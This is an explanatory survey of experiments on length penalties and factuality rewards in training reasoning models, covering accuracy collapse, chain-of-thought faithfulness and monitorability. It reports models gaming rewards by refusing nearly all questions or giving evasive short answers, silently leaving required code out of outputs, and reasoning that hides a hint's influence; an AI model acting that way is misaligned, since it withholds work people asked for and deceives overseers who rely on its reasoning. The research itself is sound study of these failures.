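Timing matters as well as strength. Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used a length reward that compares each answer with the shortest and longest in its group:

b = 0.5 − (L − L_min)/(L_max − L_min)

A correct answer receives b in full, so it gains 0.5 for being the shortest and loses 0.5 for being the longest. A wrong answer receives b only when b is negative, so it can lose up to 0.5 for being long but gains nothing for being short.

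If a correct answer also earns 1 and the length term counts in full, the shortest answer earns 1.5 when correct and 0 when wrong, while the longest earns 0.5 when correct and −0.5 when wrong. A short answer that is right a third of the time earns 0.5 on average, the same as a long answer that is always right. A long answer that is right half the time earns 0 on average, the same as a short answer that is always wrong. Early in training, when a model rarely succeeds at any length, the easiest way for it to raise its score is to write shorter answers.

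Yuan and colleagues used this reward from the start of training on logic puzzles involving two to eight people. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, quickly began giving very short answers, and its accuracy became unstable or fell. Li and colleagues report that training also collapsed when they tried Kimi's reward.

Kimi's developers had noted this danger and applied the length reward only after ordinary training. When Yuan and colleagues did the same, the model averaged 82% on the puzzles, compared with 79% without any length reward, and its final answers averaged 763 tokens instead of 2,632. The same reward therefore harmed a model that was still learning the puzzles but not one that could already solve them, as the theory predicts.

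Yuan and colleagues' own method, Short-RL, uses a "lazy" penalty that shortens answers during the main training run, which also reduces the computation needed for training. It never penalises wrong answers for their length. It also treats correct answers equally if they are within a set number of tokens of the shortest one, 200 on the logic puzzles. The penalty switches off whenever accuracy on the current batch falls more than five percentage points below its best level so far.

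On the puzzles, the resulting model averaged 93%, with final answers of 535 tokens. In a maths training run, it averaged 48.0% over five benchmarks with 1,700 tokens, while training without a length reward averaged 47.2% with 3,072 tokens. The 14-point gain on the puzzles suggests that much of the length ordinary training produced there was not useful.

Even with the 200-token allowance, the target can shrink during training, because the shortest correct answer can itself get shorter. The real safeguard is the accuracy switch, which works much like a required minimum for average success and, like that minimum, can miss losses on hard puzzles.

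### Chance and charges on wrong answers

Accuracy can fall sharply in one training run and much less in another with the same reward and settings. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* trained Qwen3-1.7B with a bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct answers and no length term for wrong ones. The original model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with an average of 5,553 tokens. After 1,200 steps, two runs that differed only in their random starting point scored 84.4% with 2,255 tokens and 59.6% with 591 tokens.

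At step 400, the two runs had almost the same accuracy, 88.6% and 87.8%, but answers in the run that later collapsed had already shrunk to 2,778 tokens, compared with 4,678 in the other. A rapid fall in length may therefore be a useful early warning of collapse.

Accuracy also fell in the better run, from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems, and from 30.0% to 10.0% on AIME 2025. The study still counted this run as stable because its test for collapse used MATH-500, which did not reveal these problems.

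The study's main claim is that penalizing wrong answers for length causes collapse. A model that fails every attempt at a question can then improve its score only by changing the length of its wrong answers. All eight methods in which the score for a wrong answer varied continuously with its length collapsed, as did one of the other six. This is fairly good evidence, although the methods also differed in other ways.

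A second experiment is less convincing. It added a penalty for wrong answers with a weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10, and all three runs collapsed. But the run at 0.01 followed almost the same path as the collapsed run without the penalty. At step 800, it scored 65.4% with 1,005 tokens, while the run without the penalty scored 67.8% with 970. If runs without the penalty collapse half the time, all three would collapse by chance one time in eight. The formula printed in the paper also penalizes a short wrong answer more than a long one, which should discourage giving up early.

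In Dai and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B collapsed even though wrong answers scored 0 at any length. Penalizing wrong answers for their length may make a collapse more likely, but a model can collapse without that penalty.

The study's remedy, ACOER, starts with a brevity bonus weighted at only 0.02. It raises the weight by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and cuts it by 5% at a time if accuracy drops by more than two points. This resembles the gradual penalties that got ANYmal to walk, except that the weight can also come down. The resulting model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, but its accuracy on the benchmark's hardest problems still fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

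### Is the penalty or the training at fault?

*DLER* argues instead that accuracy falls because of poor optimisation and that the design of the penalty matters much less. Its evidence comes mainly from DeepSeek-R1-7B, an open reasoning model, trained with a simple cut-off at 4,000 tokens.

One fault it identifies is dividing by the spread of rewards within each group, an estimate that becomes unreliable when the cut-off suddenly gives many answers zero. Under GRPO, which divides this way, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as answers became shorter. When the NVIDIA team used the spread of the whole batch instead, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points higher at a similar length.

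Another fault is clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Clipping affected only about 1% of tokens, but these included words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which models often use to start a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper limit let training reinforce these words, and the model kept exploring different ways to solve a problem.

The last fault is a lack of useful comparisons between answers to the same question. At the start of training, all 16 answers scored zero on nearly half of the questions, mostly because they ran past the cut-off. Later, all 16 scored one on about 40% of the questions. *DLER* discards these questions and samples new ones. Without this step, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit.

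With all three changes, the model scored 55.6% on AIME 2024, against 55.4% originally, while its average answer fell from 13,241 tokens to 3,230. The team then tried four forms of length penalty with the same training recipe. None was better on both accuracy and length, and each traded one for the other. One of the four, Laser, produced models that were more accurate than those its developers had released, with answers of similar or shorter length. Since the type of penalty was the same, this is good evidence that the training method matters.

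*DLER* does not show that better training would have preserved Qwen3-8B's accuracy. All four of its penalties had a target length of 4,000 tokens. Under the simple cut-off, an answer gains nothing by being shorter than that, whereas Dai and colleagues' penalty always favours the shorter of two correct answers. Neither team tested the improved training with a penalty like Dai and colleagues'.

*GDPO*, from largely the same NVIDIA team, shows that the design of the reward still matters when training includes most of *DLER*'s improvements. The model earned 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, though in some runs only correct answers could earn the length reward. The team also compared GRPO with GDPO, which scales the correctness and length rewards separately before adding them. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 for DeepSeek-R1-7B, with the share of answers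 over 4,000 tokens in brackets.

| Training method | Length reward for any short answer | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.3% (29.2%) |
| GDPO | 53.1% (0.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |

Changing the training method added 2.9 to 4.4 points and changing the reward added 3.1 to 4.6, so the two mattered about equally in this experiment. Only the combination beat the original model's score of 55.4%. Part of the gain from the conditional reward probably came from longer reasoning, since more answers exceeded the limit.

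The unconditional reward did so much harm because a short wrong answer earns 1, the same as a long correct one. A short attempt with any chance of success therefore scores higher on average than a long attempt that always succeeds. Better training can't fix this, because the reward itself is higher for the less reliable attempt. The unconditional reward cut the accuracy of another model, Qwen3-4B, from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and to 56.9% with GDPO.

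The arithmetic also fits the results when Liu and colleagues reduced the weight of the length reward. At a weight of w, a long attempt is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than w. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 left the share of overlong answers almost unchanged. The share rose clearly on AIME only at 0.25, where the required gain falls to 25 percentage points.

Retesting also only partly supported *DLER*'s claim to preserve accuracy. When Li and colleagues retested its 7B model, it scored higher than the original model on MATH-500 (93.2% against 92.1%) but lower on AIME 2024 (49.5% against 52.4%) and AIME 2025 (35.6% against 39.4%). The 1.5B model beat its original on all three tests.

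Matching the original model's accuracy is also a low standard, since further training usually improves it. When Li and colleagues trained the same 7B model with GRPO and no length penalty, it reached 57.1% on AIME 2024. So if a model trained with a length penalty only matches the original, it may score several points lower than it would have without the penalty.

*DLER* reports a loss on a stronger model, Nemotron-8B, whose AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. The team attributes the loss to the publicly available training data, which may be too easy for such a model. They recovered the accuracy by merging the trained model with the original. To do this, they took the largest quarter of the changes training had made to the weights, scaled them down by 30% and added them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7%, and its answers were still 46% shorter than the original's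 across five benchmarks.

Poor optimisation therefore explains part of the loss of accuracy, and *DLER*'s changes are worth making whatever the penalty. But the reward itself needs changing if it scores a short wrong answer above a long correct one, or if it keeps rising however short the answers get.

### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Li and colleagues' method, GR³, multiplies the task reward by a factor that falls with length. If R is the task reward and m is now the average length of all answers in the group, an answer earns

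R / (1 + α × L/m)

Li and colleagues show that when R can only be 1 or 0, this is the same as penalizing only correct answers. It makes more difference when rewards are graded, as in training for conversation, where a separate model scores the quality of each reply.

Suppose a good reply of average length scores 0.8 for quality and a poor reply a tenth as long scores 0.4. If the designer subtracts 0.5 × L/m from each score, the poor reply gets the higher reward, 0.35 against 0.30. With the multiplied reward and α = 0.33, which Li and colleagues used for maths, the good reply gets 0.60 and the poor one 0.39. Under the multiplied reward, a worthless reply gets nothing however short it is, and an almost empty reply gets a higher reward than one of average length only if its quality is at least 75% as high.

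Li and colleagues compared the two forms in training. Subtracting the penalty lowered the task reward at every penalty weight they tried, because the model quickly shortened its responses in ways that reduced their quality. When they multiplied by it instead, the task reward kept improving. On AIME 2024, their 7B model scored 60.1% with 7,923 tokens, while GRPO without a penalty scored 57.1% with 11,079.

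They also trained Qwen3-8B for conversation and tested it on Arena-Hard-Auto, where another model judges the replies. GRPO raised its score from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the average reply from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. GR³ raised the score to 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens. α was only 0.00133, which lowers the reward for a reply of average length by about 0.1%, but GRPO magnifies such small differences.

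Multiplication can still limit accuracy gains if the penalty is too strong. In maths training with α = 1, answers became much shorter, but accuracy improved much less. Li and colleagues use a short trial at the start of training to find the largest α at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost never gets a negative advantage. They also discard groups in which every answer gets the maximum score, so multiplication is not the method's only protection against lost accuracy.

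### The best length

Several of these penalised models were more accurate than models trained without a penalty, which suggests that reasoning can also be too long. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota tested this in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) by training three small models with penalties of different strengths. As average length increased, accuracy usually rose to a peak and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base was most accurate at about 6,600 tokens, scoring 24.7%. Without a penalty, it used more than 12,000 tokens and scored 19.5%.

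The same pattern appeared in code generation and under several forms of penalty. One exception was Qwen3-1.7B, whose unpenalised version matched or slightly outperformed its best penalised version.

To find out why longer reasoning can hurt accuracy, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and looked at the most common one. As reasoning got longer, that answer was correct on more questions, even where the accuracy of individual answers levelled off or fell. The individual answers had become less consistent. Someone who takes a vote among many answers may therefore want the model to reason for longer than someone who asks only once.

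Because accuracy peaks at a certain answer length, the same penalty can first help and then cause a collapse. A model that starts out writing too much becomes more accurate as its answers shorten towards that length. If the reward still favours shorter answers once the model reaches it, further training makes the model worse.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the largest commercial models, because the 2026 results from researchers at NVIDIA, Microsoft and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu all come from open models with at most eight billion parameters. Among larger released models, Moonshot AI saved Kimi's length reward for late in training, and Liu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2 does not divide by the group's spread. Both choices avoid problems seen in the smaller models, but they do not show how much accuracy, if any, models of that size lose to length control.

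## Experiments that look past accuracy: skipped steps and omitted work

A length penalty can change how a model works without changing its benchmark score. Some of the text the penalty removes is redundant. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) asked a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for the sum of 1 and 1. It wrote more than a page, checking the result with apples, fingers, tally marks and Roman numerals. After training with a length penalty, the model answered in a few sentences.

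Other text is useful in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. Maths benchmarks usually check only the final answer, so a model that stops double-checking its work loses no points as long as the answer is right. Skipping those checks could cause errors on other tasks, or hide the reason for an answer from someone reading the model's reasoning.

### Trained on maths, tested on other work

In early 2026, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open reasoning model, on 2,400 maths problems from Arora and Zanette's dataset and then tested it on quite different tasks. They also used Arora and Zanette's reward, the relative penalty on correct answers that eventually ruined Qwen3-8B in Dai and colleagues' experiment. They did not divide by the spread of rewards, a step that had sharply reduced accuracy when Arora and Zanette tried it.

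Most runs lasted about 100 training steps. The strongest penalty cut the model's output to about 15% of its original length. The researchers trained a second model, Nemotron-Nano-8B, the same way, and ran some of the tests on the 7B DeepSeek models that Arora and Zanette had already trained.

The researchers saw no collapse in these runs, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2025 held up. But each saved version of the model attempted each of the 30 problems only once. At an accuracy of around 65%, such a score has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the test could easily miss a modest loss. The researchers also struggled to shorten the reasoning further without damaging the model's abilities, so 15% may be close to the limit for this method.

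### Checking by the paragraph

In one test, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained only one, "independant". Before training, the model recited the text and checked each word, and it gave the right count in 94% of runs. After 100 training steps with a penalty weight of 0.4, it gave the right count in 84%.

The trained model failed in 16 of 100 runs. In eight of those, it had gone through the text a paragraph at a time and reported no errors. The other eight failures are close to the original model's six, so the change of method could account for most of the extra failures.

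The model chose between the two methods at the start of its reasoning, before it had written much that could be cut. The penalty had therefore affected its choice of method as well as its wording. The model could still do the job properly, since it went back to checking each word when the researchers prompted it to think step by step.

The drop from 94% to 84% is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably real, but it comes from one text with one mistake. The experiment also compares the trained model with the model before any training. A version trained for 100 steps without the penalty would show whether the penalty caused the shortcut or practice on maths problems was enough.

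### Code the model did not copy

The second test used a coding benchmark in which a model receives a class, a block of code that groups related functions called methods. The model has to turn one method into a standalone function, redirect any code that used the old method, and return the complete, working code. Most of the output is therefore copied unchanged from the input.

The researchers compared the original Qwen3-4B, a version trained for 100 steps without a penalty, and their most compressed version, trained for 100 steps at a penalty weight of 0.4 and another 60 at 0.6. They ran each task 50 times. The compressed model's success rate fell sharply on two of the tasks. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying the class, but often stopped just before the place where the old method had been, so everything after that point was missing.

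In both tasks, the missing methods needed no editing. When the researchers then reordered the code so that a method near the end used the function being moved, the model's performance recovered fully. This is good evidence that the model was leaving out text it only had to copy, and would keep writing while a necessary edit remained.

The reward is a likely cause, because it counted tokens in the final answer as well as in the reasoning and so favoured shorter answers too. A shorter answer to a maths problem usually loses only some explanation, but any code the model doesn't copy is missing from the program.

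The researchers regard this as mild laziness because the model completed the essential part of the task. That is reasonable if a programmer pastes the changes into the existing file by hand. But the prompt asked for the full code, and a tool that replaced the old file with the model's answer would delete working methods. The model therefore failed to do what the designer wanted, although dropping the edits would have been worse.

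The researchers also gave the compressed model's reasoning to another language model, which could not tell when code would be missing because the reasoning never mentioned a decision to stop early. But comparing the output with the original file would reveal this particular failure at once.

### Shorter refusals

The penalty also changed how models refused requests. The researchers gave three models 2,500 prompts asking for help with fraud or deception and had a language model sort the replies into full compliance, compliance with caveats, soft refusals that gave reasons, and hard refusals that were short and strict. They expected a length penalty to favour hard refusals because they use few tokens.

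Hard refusals were more common in all three models than in versions trained without the penalty. The reported margins of error imply increases of roughly five percentage points for Qwen3-4B, eight for the DeepSeek model and three for Nemotron. Soft refusals fell, while the share of requests the models complied with changed little and in no consistent direction. For the most part, the models refused the same proportion of requests but gave less explanation.

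A designer may want only a short refusal when someone asks for help with fraud. But a person with a legitimate purpose, such as writing a warning about a scam, then misses the explanation that might have helped them rephrase the request. The test used only suspicious prompts, so it does not show whether the penalty made the models refuse harmless ones, a problem better known from safety training.

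Ordinary conversation showed no clear change. On 100 prompts from real chats, a judge compared Qwen3-4B's answers after training with and without the penalty. It found similar levels of confident falsehood, confusion, rudeness, and excessive or insufficient information. A sample of 100 would probably reveal only large differences, but the result counts against the idea that the penalty made the model generally careless. The researchers concluded that none of the side effects they found was critically bad.

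### Does the reasoning admit what drove the answer?

Written reasoning is called faithful when it states what actually led to the answer. A length penalty could plausibly make reasoning less faithful, because leaving some of this out makes the reasoning shorter.

Researchers often test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

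Arora and Zanette found that their length penalty made reasoning less faithful. The researchers who trained Qwen3-4B found the opposite when they tested three models on 5,000 questions with several kinds of hint. Faithfulness rose in all three, and it rose more in versions whose reasoning on MATH-500 had shrunk more. One of the three was Arora and Zanette's 7B model, so a difference between models cannot explain the disagreement.

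Most of the difference between the two results comes from what each test counted as an acknowledgement. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The 2026 test used a language model as judge, and counted reasoning as faithful only if it gave the hint as a reason for the answer. A model might write that the professor prefers an option but that it must think independently, and then choose that option anyway. The keyword search would count this reasoning as faithful, but the judge would not.

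The table shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions. The counts are invented, for 100 switched answers before and after training.

| What the reasoning does | Keyword search | Stricter judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentions the hint | unfaithful | unfaithful | 40 | 50 |
| Mentions it but claims to decide independently | faithful | unfaithful | 40 | 20 |
| Gives it as a reason for the answer | faithful | faithful | 20 | 30 |

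The keyword score falls from 60% to 50%, while the judge's score rises from 20% to 30%. Both results would be accurate. The judge's standard is closer to the usual meaning of faithfulness, since a claim of independence is misleading if the hint decided the answer. But even a bare mention of the hint would be useful to someone looking for outside influence.

The position of the hint also affected the results. The rates at the start, middle and end of the prompt were quite different, so the researchers had to try several positions when they tried to reproduce Arora and Zanette's figures by counting mentions. They matched the figures for all but one of the models they compared, to within the margin of error. For their main tests, they put the hint in the middle of the question, where it changed the most answers. Placement therefore explains much of the gap between the two sets of figures. One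 measure could fall as the other rose because they defined an acknowledgement differently.

### What could explain the rise

Faithfulness rose by more than the shift to shorter reasoning can explain, even if short reasoning was already more faithful. The researchers grouped Qwen3-4B's switched answers by length and calculated how faithful the original model would have been with the trained model's mix of lengths. For the most heavily penalised version, this left about 59% of the rise unexplained. At the same length, the trained model's reasoning was still more likely than the original's to acknowledge the hint.

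The researchers also looked at backtracking, where a model interrupts itself to reconsider. Arora and Zanette had reported that their training cut backtracking from 19.14 to 6.39 times per answer on MATH-500, though shorter answers leave less room for it. The researchers used the word "wait" as a marker and found that backtracking also became rarer per token during the maths training. But among hinted answers of similar length, more backtracking went with more faithful reasoning. The fall in backtracking therefore doesn't readily explain the rise in faithfulness, and the researchers found no other convincing reason for it.

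Some of the rise could also come from the way the test selects answers. Models usually choose words with some randomness, so their answer to the same question can change even without a hint. Some switches to the hinted option are therefore accidental, and the test counts the reasoning behind them as unfaithful even though it never used the hint. Nohara and colleagues found that models' answers became less consistent as their reasoning grew longer. If shortening the reasoning makes answers more consistent, it would reduce accidental switches and raise measured faithfulness, even if the model were no more likely to disclose using the hint. Repeating each question several times with and without the hint would help test this.

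The faithfulness rate can also rise while unacknowledged influence becomes more common. If a model switches its answer to match a hint on 10% of questions and acknowledges the hint in 40% of those cases, the influence goes unacknowledged on 6% of all questions. If training raised the two figures to 20% and 60%, that share would rise to 8%. The researchers have published both the switched and the unswitched answers, so others can calculate this share.

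In a second test, the researchers asked the models directly whether the hint had been a significant input. They used both a positive and a negative form of the question, because models tend to favour either yes or no. When the earlier reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely than the original model to admit using it. This held even when both models read the same reasoning, written by the original model. This supports the idea that the penalised model was more candid, but the most worrying cases are those where the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

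### Monitoring shorter reasoning

Faithfulness matters in practice because developers use written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. In the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues define monitorability as how accurately a monitor, such as another language model, can predict a particular property of a system's behaviour from what the monitor can observe. Their score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 95% scores 0.76, while random guessing scores 0.25.

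The experiments cover more than hints. In some maths and physics problems, every correct solution has to use one of a few known methods, and the monitor looks for evidence of one in the reasoning. In some coding tasks, an honest solution is impossible, so passing the tests requires cheating, and the monitor has to find signs of it.

Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues report that monitorability was generally quite low when the monitor saw only short reasoning or only the model's actions, and they name length penalties as one reason to expect it to decline. However, they varied length with a reasoning-effort setting. A penalty during training changes the model itself and could alter what it writes at a given length, as it did in the hint tests.

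*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found some evidence in the other direction. When models are trained with rewards for answers that a program can check, allowing longer text during training may limit gains in monitorability, even when performance improves. Reasoning on harder test questions was also consistently less monitorable. Since models tend to write more on hard questions, comparing long and short reasoning can be misleading unless the questions are the same.

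These results are compatible because a shorter text can keep one kind of information and lose another. A model can acknowledge a hint in one sentence, which may remain even after heavy compression. Showing how it solved a problem may take many steps. The compressed Qwen3-4B did not indicate in its reasoning that it would leave code out. A monitor that works well on hints could therefore miss skipped work.

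The penalty experiments on faithfulness and skipped work covered only a few tasks and, like those on accuracy, used only small models. But tests of open-weight reasoning models have found that training method and model family predict faithfulness better than parameter count does, so model size may not be the main uncertainty.

Guan and colleagues suggest that developers who need to monitor a system replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be as capable and easier to monitor, but it takes more compute to run overall. They also found that a monitor does better if it can ask the model follow-up questions and read the reasoning behind the replies. This keeps the original answer short and uses extra compute only when someone wants to check it.

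## Experiments that punish mistakes: short answers and refusals

A penalty on mistakes can shorten a model's answers even when length itself isn't penalized, because the model can avoid false claims by making no claims. Developers use such penalties to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. Safety training has a similar weakness, since a refusal is almost always safe. In several experiments, models ended up saying very little or refusing nearly everything. Some models, though, learned to give short answers or refuse by imitating examples, not from the reward.

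### Why precision favours short answers

To score a long answer, researchers usually have a language model split it into separate claims and check each one against web pages or a reference text. If these sources support S of the T claims, the answer's precision is S/T. An answer with a single claim, if correct, therefore scores 1, the same as an answer with twenty correct claims. Suppose a model states ten facts it is certain of, for an expected precision of 1. Adding an eleventh that it is 90% sure of lowers the expected precision to about 0.99. The safest way for the model to score well is to state only the fact it is surest of.

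Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, report that training on factual precision alone taught their model to give much shorter and less detailed answers. They propose this reward instead:

S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μB

B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

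The first term is precision with an extra 1 in the denominator, which avoids division by zero. It also gives longer answers a small advantage, since one correct claim scores 0.5 and twenty score 0.95. That advantage soon shrinks. After ten claims that are certain to be true, the term is 0.91, and an eleventh raises it on average only if it has more than a 91% chance of being true.

The second term rewards detail. With λ at 0.1, the eleventh claim is worth adding if it has at least an 82% chance of being true. With λ at 0.01, the threshold is 90%, so the term has little effect.

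The third term discourages padding. When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version of the model said in one sentence that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with different parts of this reward. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

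| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

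In this comparison, the precision term alone did not make answers less detailed. The extra 1 in the denominator and the model's starting point may have helped prevent this. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues had trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question. This training raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% and cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. It also taught the model a new reasoning format, so selecting for precision may not explain the whole drop in supported claims.

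Irrelevance is the bigger problem in the table. Rewarding detail without relevance gave the highest precision and the lowest win rate, because the model added true statements that did not answer the question. Adding the relevance term fixed this, though precision was 1.6 points lower than with the precision-only reward.

Answers can also shrink under a plain reward for accuracy. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) trained models to answer questions about images, and responses became steadily shorter as the accuracy reward rose. Penalising any wrong answer that was shorter than the shortest correct answer in its group stabilised the length. Correct answers are not penalised, however short they are. The penalty needs at least one correct answer in the group, so it cannot help on questions that the model always gets wrong.

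### Paying for the missing detail

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter reward. A long answer earns 1 if every claim in it has support and 0 otherwise. It loses 0.2 for formatting faults and up to 0.2 for giving little information.

Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct. A detailed answer with 15 claims is entirely correct 46% of the time, so it scores 0.46 on average. A short answer with three claims is entirely correct 86% of the time and averages 0.66, even after losing the full 0.2 for lack of detail.

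Answers got shorter, but the effect on the number of correct claims varied. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs, Qwen3-4B went from 22.6 claims per answer to 14.7, and the share that were correct rose from 89.9% to 97.3%. The average answer therefore lost about six correct claims and two false ones. On biographies, claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 8.0, but the correct share rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, so the average number of correct claims rose from 4.8 to 6.1.

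The trained model also refused about 30% of the biography requests. Wang and colleagues count a refusal that contains no claims as a correct response, so refusals could account for most of the rise in the share of fully correct biographies from 5.0% to 44.2%.

They describe brief, evasive answers as a common form of reward hacking in their experiments, and they tried two ways to prevent them. In one, a judge compared each answer with the original model's and rewarded the more informative one. This barely raised the number of claims, perhaps because the original model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge kept choosing the short ones.

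The other method divided the number of claims in an answer by the number in the original model's answer and used the result, capped at 1, as a reward. Answers became longer again, but their accuracy was the lowest of the methods compared on all three long-answer benchmarks, probably because the ratio counts false claims as well as true ones. Chen and colleagues' detail term avoids this problem by counting only supported claims, but the model can still add irrelevant ones.

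### The arithmetic of declining

Many rewards for short factual questions give explicit credit for declining to answer. If a right answer earns r, a wrong one earns w and declining earns a, a model with a chance p of being right should answer only when

p > (a − w) / (r − w)

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a model +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If the model has probability p of being right, an attempt earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, which is more than 1 only if p is above two-thirds. A model that gets 60% of questions right but can't tell which ones would score highest by declining all of them. On a benchmark where a model is right 2% of the time, an attempt averages −0.94, compared with +1 for declining.

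*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses another common rule, which gives +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ).

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Decline | Answer when confidence is above |
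|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, short questions | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Error penalty, λ = 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |
| Error penalty, λ = 4.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 0 | 82% |

A high threshold can be appropriate. A service that gives drug doses should probably decline to answer whenever it is less than 82% sure, while a bad guess in a quiz game does little harm.

Some methods treat the reward for declining to answer as an adjustable setting. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop partway through its reasoning and uses a fixed reward for stopping to control how often it does. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a method for search agents, sets the reward separately for each question. It estimates the model's chance of success beforehand and gives a larger reward for refusing when that chance is low. If the model starts refusing too often or too rarely during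 training, the method adjusts the reward to correct this.

### Fewer errors without more right answers

KnowRL also rewards the share of facts in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports. Ren and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model this way and tested it on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of difficult factual questions. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%.

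Those percentages imply that the model got five questions right both before and after training, so all the improvement came from declining 61 more questions. Ren and colleagues interpret this as the model learning the limits of its knowledge. That may be true, but the test provides little evidence for it. The model was wrong on 98% of its original attempts, so declining at random would also have removed mostly wrong answers and, on average, kept three or four of the five right ones.

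In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced KnowRL and four other methods. In their first four KnowRL runs, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions, and its average output shrank from 344 tokens to 89. Two of these runs used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the rate in the KnowRL paper. The other two used the paper's settings but skipped an initial stage in which the model imitates good answers. In a fifth run, which used the paper's settings and included the initial stage, the model refused only 0.2% of the time.

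The run that avoided collapse earned a reward of about −0.64. A refusal earns +1 for declining and at worst −1 for bad formatting, so a model that always refused would have earned at least 0. The useful model had therefore not found the best-scoring policy. This is the reverse of what happened with ANYmal, which got stuck standing still although walking probably scored better. A gentler learning rate and a better starting point kept the model from collapsing, but the reward still favoured refusal.

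Amatya and colleagues also tested the trained model that Ren and colleagues had released, using 500 SimpleQA questions.

| | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score (%) | 2.00 | 5.71 |
| Questions declined (%) | 10.2 | 93.0 |
| Right answers, of 500 | 9 | 2 |

Although the number of right answers fell from nine to two, the score nearly tripled because it leaves out refusals. It went from nine right answers out of 449 attempts to two out of 35. With so few right answers, the score is also very uncertain.

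### One-word answers and a common test

FAITH, another of the five methods, produced very short answers instead of refusals. It estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question, writes this estimate into the prompt, and adjusts the reward based on it. In Amatya and colleagues' reproduction, the average biography shrank from 274 words to three.

The answers shrank to three words in the supervised stage, where the model imitates the short reference answers of question-answering datasets. Reinforcement learning came afterwards and left the length unchanged, so the reward did not cause the short answers. The reproduced model also almost never refused, although FAITH is supposed to reward appropriate refusals and classified 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown to the model.

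These tiny biographies had the highest precision of any method, at 37.4%, although they contained only 0.4 supported claims on average, compared with 12.0 from the original model. On a set of general instructions, FAITH's precision was 10.1% when answers without any claims counted as zero and 78.1% when they were excluded. FAITH scored lowest on both the biographies and the general instructions under a measure that also considered how many facts an answer contained.

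To compare the five methods fairly, Amatya and colleagues used each one to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. FLAME and FactAlign learn from answers that an automatic check has sorted by factuality, and FactGRPO is Chen and colleagues' method. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Method | SimpleQA: right (%) | SimpleQA: declined (%) | SimpleQA: right when attempted (%) | TruthfulQA: right (%) |
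|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.4 | 81.2 | 18.1 | 41.6 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 85.1 | 21.5 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 81.3 | 17.1 | 43.5 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 82.2 | 18.0 | 40.3 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 23.1 |
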